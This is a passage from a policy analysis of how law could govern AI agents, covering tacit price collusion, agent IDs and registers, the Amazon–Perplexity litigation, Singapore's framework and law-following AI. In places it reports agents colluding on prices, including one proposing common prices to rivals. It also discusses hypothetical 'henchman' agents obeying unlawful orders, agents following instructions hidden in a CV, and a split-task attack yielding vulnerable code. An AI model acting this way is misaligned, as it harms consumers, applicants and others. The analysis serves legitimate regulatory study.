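Trading law mainly targets disorder, but the colluding agents in the experiments often produced stable prices. Competition law addresses collusion directly, but it generally requires some form of coordination between firms. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices, and the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm is normally allowed to watch a rival's public prices and adjust its own in response.

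Two merchants who used the agents from Fish and colleagues' experiment would therefore probably break neither law. They would not have contacted each other and might not know why their prices stayed high. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

The legal position changes if the agents exchange messages. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts the case and warns that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an agent in the traditional sense. The liability of the firm using the agent is clearer. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The European Commission's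 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control and hold the firm liable for what it does.

Antitrust enforcement also targets competitors that use the same pricing service. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their private data. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. Keppo and colleagues see their results on unequal data access as support for the theory behind the case.

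Two states have changed their own laws:

- **California's AB 325**, in force since January 2026, covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price.
- **New York's law on rent-setting algorithms**, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendations of software that coordinates data from several owners. A landlord can break it without ever speaking to another landlord.

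The two merchants might be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition, since both agents run on GPT-4 and each uses the other's prices. But the merchants would have no agreement and would not have coerced anyone. New York's law goes further but covers only rental housing. Neither statute clearly prohibits separately run agents from keeping prices high without communicating.

A law could target the high price itself. Garra tested this in seven runs with each set of instructions, measuring prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under the first instructions, prices averaged 0.57 without regulation. A warning in the prompt that an authority was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24, and a penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed prices below the competitive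 level for that market. The penalty worked best of the measures that left the number of sellers unchanged, but Garra could calculate it only because the simulation supplied the competitive price. A real authority would have to estimate that price and could punish a shop that charged more because its costs had risen.

### Applying trading rules to open networks

Competition law applies wherever firms compete, so it also covers agents on the open internet. Trading law is harder to apply there because many of its controls depend on an exchange.

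| Control in EU trading law | Who applies it | Equivalent for an open network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Trading firms, with test facilities from the exchange | Firms could test together, but no operator has to provide a place to do it |
| Limits on orders | Trading firms and exchanges | A website or payment service can limit requests, but agents may go elsewhere |
| Kill function | Trading firms; exchanges can also cancel orders | A firm can stop its own agents, but not another firm's agent that has accepted a task |
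| Trading halt | Exchanges | A platform can pause its own service, but nobody can pause the whole network |
| Order records with synchronised clocks | Trading firms and exchanges | Each firm keeps its own logs, which may have different formats and clocks |

The duty not to contribute to disorder could apply to AI agents even where there is no exchange. A law could require B to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that its assistants don't overwhelm a shared service when thousands of them run at once. B can test this by itself, using copies of its product.

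Other controls work because exchanges decide who may trade and accept orders only in a fixed format. An exchange can automatically reject an order for a million shares, for example. But agents may message each other in ordinary text, and a filter cannot easily detect whether "let's both be sensible this season" is a proposal to fix prices.

### Proposals for duties where agents interact

Nugteren recommends joint tests in a shared environment for high-risk systems and general-purpose models likely to interact with other agents. The tests would examine how systems behave when they compete, receive conflicting instructions or meet agents with different goals. They could have caught the driving failure, which appeared within 40 scenes. The tests would give less assurance about pricing, because Keppo and colleagues' results varied with the number of sellers and the agents' data. Developers would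 need to test several combinations of these and repeat the tests when the market changed.

She also proposes common standards for logs, and coordinated investigations led by the AI Office when systems from different providers cause harm together. Outsiders could report suspected incidents, since customers may notice a pattern across firms that no provider can see in its own records. However, Keppo and colleagues found weaker collusion when access to data was unequal, so giving competitors each other's logs could make collusion easier. Firms should therefore give sensitive logs to an authority or independent investigator, not to one another.

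Rate limits would restrict how many requests, bookings or payments an agent can make in a given period. They suit the restaurant problem because the harm comes from volume. They would do little about pricing agents, which can keep prices high even if they change them only once a day.

A duty for whoever runs the protocol or platform is the hardest proposal to define. The publisher of a protocol such as A2A sets the format for agents' messages but may never see the messages themselves. It could include standard fields for logging and stop commands, but it couldn't investigate an incident. A marketplace, cloud host or payment company sees some of the activity and can refuse service. Monitoring duties would make more sense for these companies, much as trading law places such duties on brokers that provide direct access to markets.

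Nugteren wants to achieve most of this through guidance, standards and pilots under the existing AI Act. In an October 2025 brief, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, calls for controls while agents operate and for amendments to the Act (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). Platform duties would probably require such amendments, since guidance cannot create new duties.

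The main objection is that nobody controls an open network. A payment company doesn't know why two agents chose the same price, and a marketplace sees only the sales on its own site. Making either responsible for the whole result would punish it for harm it cannot prevent. Either company might also block small firms' agents to protect itself, or agents might move to services with fewer checks.

Supporters of platform duties can reply that each gatekeeper would be responsible only for the part it controls. The 2010 crash partly supports this. A trading pause on the futures exchange helped that market recover, but many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges. US regulators then introduced a common rule that paused trading in a volatile share on every exchange at once. They could do this because they already supervised all the exchanges, whereas no authority has a list of every service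 that agents use.

Partial control would be enough to address some harms. A marketplace could show cheaper sellers more prominently. Keppo and colleagues say others have studied this approach with older pricing algorithms. Changing the display would not help if the two sellers sold through their own websites. A restaurant-booking platform could limit each customer to two unconfirmed tables per evening, which would reduce the 5,000 holds in the example to 1,000. To enforce the limit, the platform would need to know which agents act for the same customer.

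## Identifying and registering individual agents

The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the AI Act would not help a booking platform enforce its limit of two unconfirmed tables per customer. B's assistant can disclose that it is AI in a line at the end of an email, but anyone can type the same line.

An agent ID is a record or credential that lets others identify which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. A public register also lets people who have never dealt with the agent look it up. A law can require any one of disclosure, IDs and registration without the other two. With a booking agent, a restaurant clerk needs only disclosure, the platform needs an ID, and a regulator that wants to know who runs such agents needs a register.

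### What an instance ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. Instances of one product need separate IDs because they can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

The ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a system number followed by an instance number. The attributes are facts that the ID contains or links to. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three:

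- the system card, which describes the system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instance that started this one and of any instances it has started

They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

An instance, in their sense, is roughly one chat session. If a user saves a session and reloads it later, the session would keep its old ID, because earlier incidents and instructions still help explain how the agent behaves. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both answers, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original.

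The company that runs the agent for its users issues the ID. Chan and colleagues call this company the deployer, but under the AI Act it would usually be the provider, here B. The services and agents that B's assistant contacts would check the ID automatically, and auditors or regulators could get it later from records. The check has to guard against someone altering the ID in transit, forging an ID in B's name, or attaching B's genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and B's digital signature prevents forgery. Preventing the ID from being attached to a different agent requires a technical link between the ID and the agent's own messages.

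An ID that passes every check can still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

Chan and colleagues claim only modest benefits for agent IDs. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies, and each sub-agent makes scam phone calls. The telephone company stores the sub-agents' IDs, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But the police might also trace the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, particularly where agents move money or contact people. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a lower limit on requests. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), extends the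 idea to other shared systems outside the agent, since training an agent to behave well does not help strangers find out who is responsible for it.

### How an agent proves whom it acts for

An ID that names C as the principal is useful only if C really authorised the agent. Digital signatures can prove this. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign, and a public key, which lets anyone check the signature. When B's assistant has a sub-agent read CVs, the process could run as follows:

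1. C signs a credential stating that the assistant, identified by its public key, may read the applicants' folder until 18:00.
2. The assistant starts the sub-agent, which has its own keys, and signs a narrower credential that lets it read the folder for fifteen minutes.
3. The sub-agent asks C's document store for a CV and presents both credentials.
4. The store sends a random number, which the sub-agent signs with its private key. This shows that it holds the key and has not merely copied the credentials.
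5. The store checks the signatures and expiry times, and confirms that the second credential grants nothing beyond the first.

If C cancels the first credential and the store checks for cancellations, the sub-agent's credential stops working too. C can therefore cut off a whole chain of sub-agents without finding each one.

The two ID records might look like this:

| Field | Office assistant | Sub-agent that reads CVs |
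|---|---|---|
| Identifier | B-assistant-4.2:7f3a | B-extract-1.1:c20d |
| Issuer | Company B | Company B |
| Principal | Company C | Company C |
| Model | A's large model, March version | A's small model, January version |
| Started by | C's personnel manager (C holds the name) | B-assistant-4.2:7f3a |
| Valid | 10:02 to 18:00 | 10:04 to 10:19 |
| Permissions | Read applicants' folder; change calendars; draft emails; start sub-agents | Read applicants' folder |
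| Needs approval | Sending email to applicants | Not applicable, since it cannot send email |
| Sub-agents | c20d and two others | None |
| Past incidents | Link to B's database | Link to B's database |
| Contact for faults | B's support desk | B's support desk |
| Signatures | B signs the record, C the permissions | B signs the record, the assistant the permissions |

The rejected applicant would not see these records, because she never dealt with the assistant directly. If an authority or court obtained them, they would show that C's personnel manager started the process and that this sub-agent had read-only access. The authority or court would still need the logs to find out why the applicant ranked low.

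The signatures also do not show that the assistant is doing what C wants. If the assistant follows instructions hidden in a CV, it still presents the same valid credentials. Delegation links an AI's action to a human principal, which *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls "thin" identity.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Much of the technology for identifying and authorising agents already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering for agents. OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to another, and the Model Context Protocol already uses it to authorise agents. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software. NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products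 and publish a practical guide. One possible use case is an agent that manages calendars and recommends decisions, similar to B's assistant.

The paper, a draft for consultation, asks whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It also asks how to tie an action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

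NIST limits the first project to agents inside an organisation that can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project would therefore cover C's assistant and its sub-agents, but not the translation company's agent or a stranger's agent on the booking platform, which are the agents for which a counterparty most needs an ID. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. The project will produce guidance that companies do not have to follow.

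### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon has gone to court to try to make outside agents identify themselves. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon argued that this violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

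On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon's site. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect. The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August.

The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

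The decision covers only "access" under the two anti-hacking laws, based on evidence from an early stage of the case. Cooley notes that the result could differ for a company that controls its agent more closely or whose own servers contact the website. The court left contract and tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling does not settle whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

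MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's Comet. Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

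A website cannot easily block an agent that does not identify itself, such as Meta's Muse. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may read. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file barred 99 named agents, including several of Meta's, from the entire site. Muse sends no name, and Meta says that the agent's browsing will appear as the user's activity. An agent can also ignore the file. Amazon's conditions of use are no better at keeping Muse out, because they bind the shopper who accepted them and not Meta.

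Websites can more easily block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and argues that they should operate openly and accept a shop's refusal. But a large shop could also refuse agents because they find customers better prices elsewhere. Circuit Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost. A requirement to identify agents would probably meet less resistance if the law also limited large platforms' grounds for refusing them.

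### Registers of companies and products

A US Senate bill, S. 5051 (the AI AGENT Act), combines these two ideas. CyberScoop reports that the bill would let users of platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers choose an agent to act for them on those platforms. In return, the agent's provider would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the bill as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents.

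According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would also require agents and their providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before representing a user, and agents to keep real-time records of their actions that the user could see. But the summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the bill's sponsor, describes the FTC's registration process as one for providers. In that case, a user who started twenty instances of a registered product would presumably not add twenty entries to the register.

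The EU's register of high-risk AI systems lists products. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the Commission to run the register, and Article 49 requires providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III to register before sale. Each entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. A provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks must also register. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement and migration are in a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

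If B sold its recruitment assistant to 10,000 employers and each ran it a thousand times a day, the database would contain one entry for ten million daily runs. C would not appear in it, because private employers, unlike public authorities, generally do not have to register their use of a listed high-risk system. If the rejected applicant knew the assistant's name, she could look up what it is for and who made it, but the database would not show that C had used it.

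China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. They must also display the filing number. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this requirement to public generative AI services that could have the same effects. An agent offered to the Chinese public may therefore need a filing, but the filing covers the service as a whole, and no Chinese rule appears to require a separate entry for each running agent.

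### Werbach's register of agents

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes to register agents themselves. He argues that contract and tort law cannot work properly when nobody can identify the responsible party, trace the cause or find money to pay a claim. He takes company law as his model. A company comes into existence through registration, and an agent would likewise become an object with a defined legal status when someone registered it. He proposes three tiers:

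- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined attributes and gives legal protection in return, with limited liability as the incentive. Courts could remove the protection, as they sometimes do when owners abuse a company.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract that both people and software can read, with terms for resolving disputes.

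The bond is the most useful part for victims. If an agent with a €50,000 bond caused €80,000 of damage, the victim could collect the first €50,000 even if the owner had disappeared. Whether the victim could recover the other €30,000 would depend on how far limited liability protected the owner. Limited liability, which attracts owners to the register, could therefore leave some victims worse off than they would be under ordinary liability law.

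Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and insurance to encourage more registration, so the scheme would not need a government mandate. This is plausible for companies that want to look trustworthy. Fraudsters would not register, and the register would affect them only if banks, shops or telephone companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. Limited liability also needs a legal basis, which a private register cannot create by itself.

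He would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft technical standard, already describes such a register, in which each agent's identifier leads to a registration file and a separate register records its reputation. The draft calls the identifier "censorship-resistant". This resistance would be awkward in a legal register, because an authority must be able to correct false entries and EU data protection law sometimes requires deletion. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) goes beyond registration and advocates a new legal entity for agents.

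### How many entries a register would need

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If we assume each agent runs for one hour, the platform would start 30,000 new agents an hour. A register of instances would need 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 entries a day for this one platform, or about 263 million a year.

The result depends heavily on how long the agents exist. AI Frontiers argues that an ID protocol should work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

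| Average life of an agent | New entries a day, with 30,000 running at once |
|---|---|
| One day | 30,000 |
| One hour | 720,000 |
| One minute | 43.2 million |
| 20 milliseconds | 129.6 billion |

Storing the 720,000 entries would be easy. At two kilobytes each, they would take up 1.44 gigabytes a day, and public logs of website certificates already receive millions of entries daily. Having officials review every entry would be impractical. At one minute per entry, this would take 12,000 hours a day, or 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Fifteen people could check a random 1%, but most of the agents they checked would already have stopped running.

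Fees would also be a problem. A charge of €1 per instance would cost this platform €720,000 a day, and even one cent would cost €7,200.

A register could instead list operators, agent designs or long-lived agents. Suppose the platform uses 20 designs and updates each one monthly, and 300 of its 30,000 agents last thirty days while the rest last an hour.

| What the register lists | Entries for this platform | What an investigator learns | How someone could avoid it |
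|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 | Whom to contact | Register a shell company |
| Agent designs | 20, plus 240 updates a year | The product's model, tools and tests | Add tools or memory after registration |
| Agents that live for more than a day | 10 new ones a day | Which lasting agent acted, and for whom | Restart the agent every 23 hours |
| All instances | About 713,000 new ones a day | Which run acted, if its operator registered it | Fail to register some runs |

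Registering operators gives the most information for the least work, since an investigator usually first needs a person or company to question. Registration would not show which of an operator's agents caused a particular harm. A register of designs resembles the EU database and shares its weakness, because two agents of the same design can have very different permissions and memories.

A register of long-lived agents would cover those that have had time to accumulate memory, money and contacts. To stop operators from restarting agents to avoid registration, the law could treat an agent that continues from saved memory as the same agent, as Chan and colleagues do for reloaded sessions. But lifespan is a poor measure of danger, because an agent with access to a company's bank account could empty it within minutes.

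The best combination is probably a public register of operators, with additional entries for long-lived agents that control large sums or important systems. Operators would record the IDs of short-lived instances in their own signed logs and give them to investigators on request, much as trading firms keep order records. Six months of these records for Anthropic's platform would total about 132 million entries and 264 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

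### Agents without IDs

Anyone can download an open-source agent and run it at home, where no company issues an ID or checks for one. Chan and colleagues reply that services could require IDs and that users could get them free from an automated issuer, as websites get certificates from Let's Encrypt.

This would keep honest hobbyists from losing access to services, but an automated certificate proves only that someone controls a key or a web address. Many phishing sites have valid certificates. To find out who is responsible for an agent, the issuer would have to check a person's or company's identity, which costs money and excludes people who cannot or will not provide documents.

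If a shop requires IDs only from agents, an agent without one can also pass as a human customer by using an ordinary browser. The tests that websites use to detect bots are becoming less reliable as AI improves. An ID requirement is therefore easiest to enforce where the service already identifies its human customers, as banks do. For restaurant bookings, a small deposit on each table might work better than an ID, because it discourages mass bookings by both people and agents.

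The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had no reason to show the company an ID. Internal records of individual agent instances might still have helped OpenAI recognise the agents as its own sooner.

### Stolen and lent credentials

A thief who copies an agent's private key can act in the agent's name until the credential expires or its owner cancels it. A short lifetime limits the damage and makes the key far less valuable than one that stays valid for a year. The CV sub-agent's credential is valid for fifteen minutes, so a thief who copies the key halfway through has less than eight minutes to use it.

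*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, would tie each identity to a physical device with a built-in key that nobody can copy. Someone who wanted a thousand fake identities would have to buy a thousand devices, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $50 each. At that price, separate identities for the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform would cost $1.5 million. Sharing devices among agents would reduce the cost, but each ID would then identify a device rather than an agent.

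Neither method stops C from letting another firm use its authorised assistant, or from using the assistant to buy something and pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. C would risk its own reputation, which may deter a well-known employer but not a newly formed company.

Stolen IDs can also lead to false accusations. If a hijacked agent sends fraudulent invoices under C's credential, the record makes C look responsible. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against using an ID as the only evidence in an investigation. A law could presume that C was responsible but let C rebut this with its logs.

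### Privacy

An ID can reveal a great deal about a user even if it contains no name. If a personal agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three can combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies. Governments could also demand the issuer's list of users. A public register of instances would expose companies' activities too. If C's personnel department started a recruitment agent, competitors could see the entry and conclude that C was hiring.

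AI Frontiers recommends that IDs collect little data and that clear rules govern who may use it. It describes a workshop where participants designed a system that ties agents to humans without making everyone's identity public. A simpler technique, found in existing login standards, is for the issuer to give each service a different identifier for the same customer. The pharmacy and the bank then see unrelated numbers, while the booking platform sees one number for all of C's agents and can enforce its limit of two tables.

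C could get around this limit by using two booking platforms, because neither would know that C also held tables on the other. Only the issuer could match the two numbers, so the law would have to specify when the issuer may do so. Requiring a court order seems right for a criminal investigation but too slow for a restaurant that needs to know by Friday evening which bookings are real.

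## Duties written specifically for agents

A restaurant can use an agent ID to identify the company behind a booking, but the ID doesn't make the company limit what its agent books. A law could require such limits by placing duties on the people who build or run the agent, for example by requiring C to approve every email to an applicant. It could also regulate the agent's own conduct, for example by forbidding B's assistant to discriminate, and B would then have to build the assistant to comply.

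### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is meant for companies that build their own agents and those that buy them. The digital ministry's 22 January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA published a revised version of the framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

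IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how freely it chooses its own steps). An agent that can read files but not change them has a small action-space, even if nobody approves its steps. Before using an agent, a company should consider how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach. It should then give the agent only the access its task requires, and never more than the person authorising it has.

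For example, in one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers before letting an agent handle them.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
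| 10% | Security changes, production releases | Nothing |

IMDA also wants companies to divide responsibility among their staff. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set minimum safeguards, and users report faults. Companies should also tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is weaker than requiring a named person, because a supervising agent cannot answer to a court and a department may have hundreds of staff. PwC Singapore does better by keeping a "use case owner" accountable for its report-writing agents.

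High-stakes and irreversible actions should require human approval, and companies should check that reviewers consider each action before approving it. Reviewers who almost never overrule the agent, or who spend only two seconds on each decision, may be approving everything automatically. When no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow many times before release, with agents running both alone and together. Companies should then introduce agents gradually. For example, Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. After release, automatic alerts should stop an agent that attempts something unauthorised.

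IMDA's advice on later changes would help C more than the EU's single test of substantial modification. Under that advice, a reworded prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a review, so the slow drift in C's rankings could prompt one, but only if someone measured the drift.

Two other case studies resemble C's situation. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. By default, the drug company MSD confines other vendors' agents to those vendors' own platforms. If C had done both, a recruiter would have decided the shortlist, and the assistant could not have sent CVs to an unknown translation agent.

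The case studies are the companies' own accounts and mostly describe controls, with little data on whether harm fell. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores IMDA's advice may find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care.

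### Binding rules

Binding rules written for agents appear to be much rarer. The main categories in South Korea's AI Basic Act are high-impact and generative AI, and it has no separate category for agents. China's filing rules likewise apply to services, whether or not an agent provides them.

American states have had one rule on software agents for decades. Nearly all of them have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The rule protects the other party to the contract, but it does not require anyone to make an agent safe.

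California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would go further and make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the same conduct by an adult human would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

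Regulators elsewhere have mostly explained how existing law applies to agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists commentary from the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities.

### What agency law adds

Noam Kolt, a co-author of *Regulating AI Agents*, takes a more general approach in his Notre Dame Law Review article "Governing AI Agents". He starts from the problems of delegating work to people. An employee often knows more about the work than the employer does, has some discretion over how to do it, and may not be loyal. Economists study these as principal-agent problems. The law of agency addresses them with duties, such as acting loyally and within one's authority.

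Employers usually manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may work badly for AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. A bonus does not motivate software, and a manager cannot watch a thousand instances at once. He proposes three principles for new rules and technical systems:

- **Inclusivity:** agents should serve the interests of other people as well as their users.
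- **Visibility:** people should be able to find out where agents operate and what they do.
- **Liability:** the law should allocate responsibility for harm among those who build and use agents.

These principles are too general to enforce as they stand, but they show that an agent's loyalty to its principal can harm other people. If C's manager orders unlawful discrimination and the assistant obeys, it is loyal to its principal but harms the applicants.

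### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents be loyal to their principals only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good. A henchman might avoid an obvious fraud but commit one that would probably go undetected.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to read laws in ordinary language, reason about them and refuse to break them. They focus mainly on future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. Older proposals would instead have translated a few legal rules into code.

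O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor". The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without making it a legal person or giving it rights. The law already does the reverse for small children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

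One objection to these duties is that an agent is a tool, and the law punishes the person who stabs someone, not the knife. Proponents reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Duties on agents would also help victims sue people and companies. An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful, so applying the same rule to a company and its agent requires a court to be able to call the agent's conduct wrongful.

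People would still bear the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest damages and fines for those who develop, possess, deploy or use henchmen. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, especially government, would first have to show that it follows the law. Other options include rules that nullify what henchmen do and technical barriers that keep them off large computing systems. An authority would have to run the tests and grant permission, which would take the same scarce specialists the AI Office needs.

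The case for checking in advance is strongest in government because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. In one of the article's scenarios, a president orders a team of military agents to kill a senator, and the agents hack the senator's campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, but the agents have no equivalent duty, and the president might be immune from prosecution.

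### An unlawful order at Company C

Suppose C's manager tells the assistant to leave out women who might soon have children. This is direct sex discrimination under EU law. A henchman would leave them out and might record a harmless-sounding reason. A law-following assistant would refuse and could offer to rank everyone on lawful criteria.

The manager could still reject the women, but she would have to do it by hand, and the assistant's refusal would remain in the log as evidence. C would be liable for the discrimination either way, but B could now also face a penalty for supplying an assistant that obeyed.

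However, the proposal might not cover this case. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and are unsure when to require law-following agents outside high-stakes settings such as government. A private employer's breach of discrimination law does not clearly fall within these areas, so a legislature that wanted to protect job applicants would have to include discrimination law explicitly.

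The manager could also divide the order between agents. One could estimate which applicants are likely to take long leave, supposedly for workforce planning, and another could delete a list of names. Neither would have the whole plan. Dividing a task this way can work well. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Nugteren, combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. A duty to refuse would therefore have to apply to the orchestrator, which is more likely to detect the purpose of the whole task.

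### Whose law, and who interprets it

B's assistant may run on an Irish server and follow a German manager's instructions to assess an applicant in Spain. EU countries share minimum rules on discrimination in hiring, so the answer will often be the same whichever country's law applies. Sometimes two laws conflict so that an agent cannot obey both, as when an American court orders a company to hand over data that EU law forbids it to transfer.

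O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of laws to future research. Their focus on a core of basic laws reduces the problem, since murder, theft and fraud are crimes almost everywhere. It helps less with employment, privacy and speech, where national laws differ more. In those areas, a legislature would need to specify which country's law the agent must follow, perhaps that of the affected person's country.

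A rule can also be unclear within one country. The manager might ask the assistant to prefer applicants without career gaps, a preference that may disadvantage women. The preference is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way for the employer to achieve a legitimate aim. To judge this, the assistant would need to know why the job requires unbroken experience.

O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk, but expect it to consult lawyers in hard cases. The lawyers might be specialist AI systems, because asking a human every time would make agents much slower. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly in 82.2% of tests on LegalBench, a 2023 benchmark, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, and agents can look up the text of a law instead of relying on recall.

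Even a more accurate model would create a problem of scale. A lawyer who misunderstands the rule on career gaps misleads a few clients, but if B's assistant misunderstands it, every employer that uses the product gets the same wrong answer. Courts would have the final word only if someone sued, and few employers would sue over a refused request, so B's reading could become the working rule for thousands of companies.

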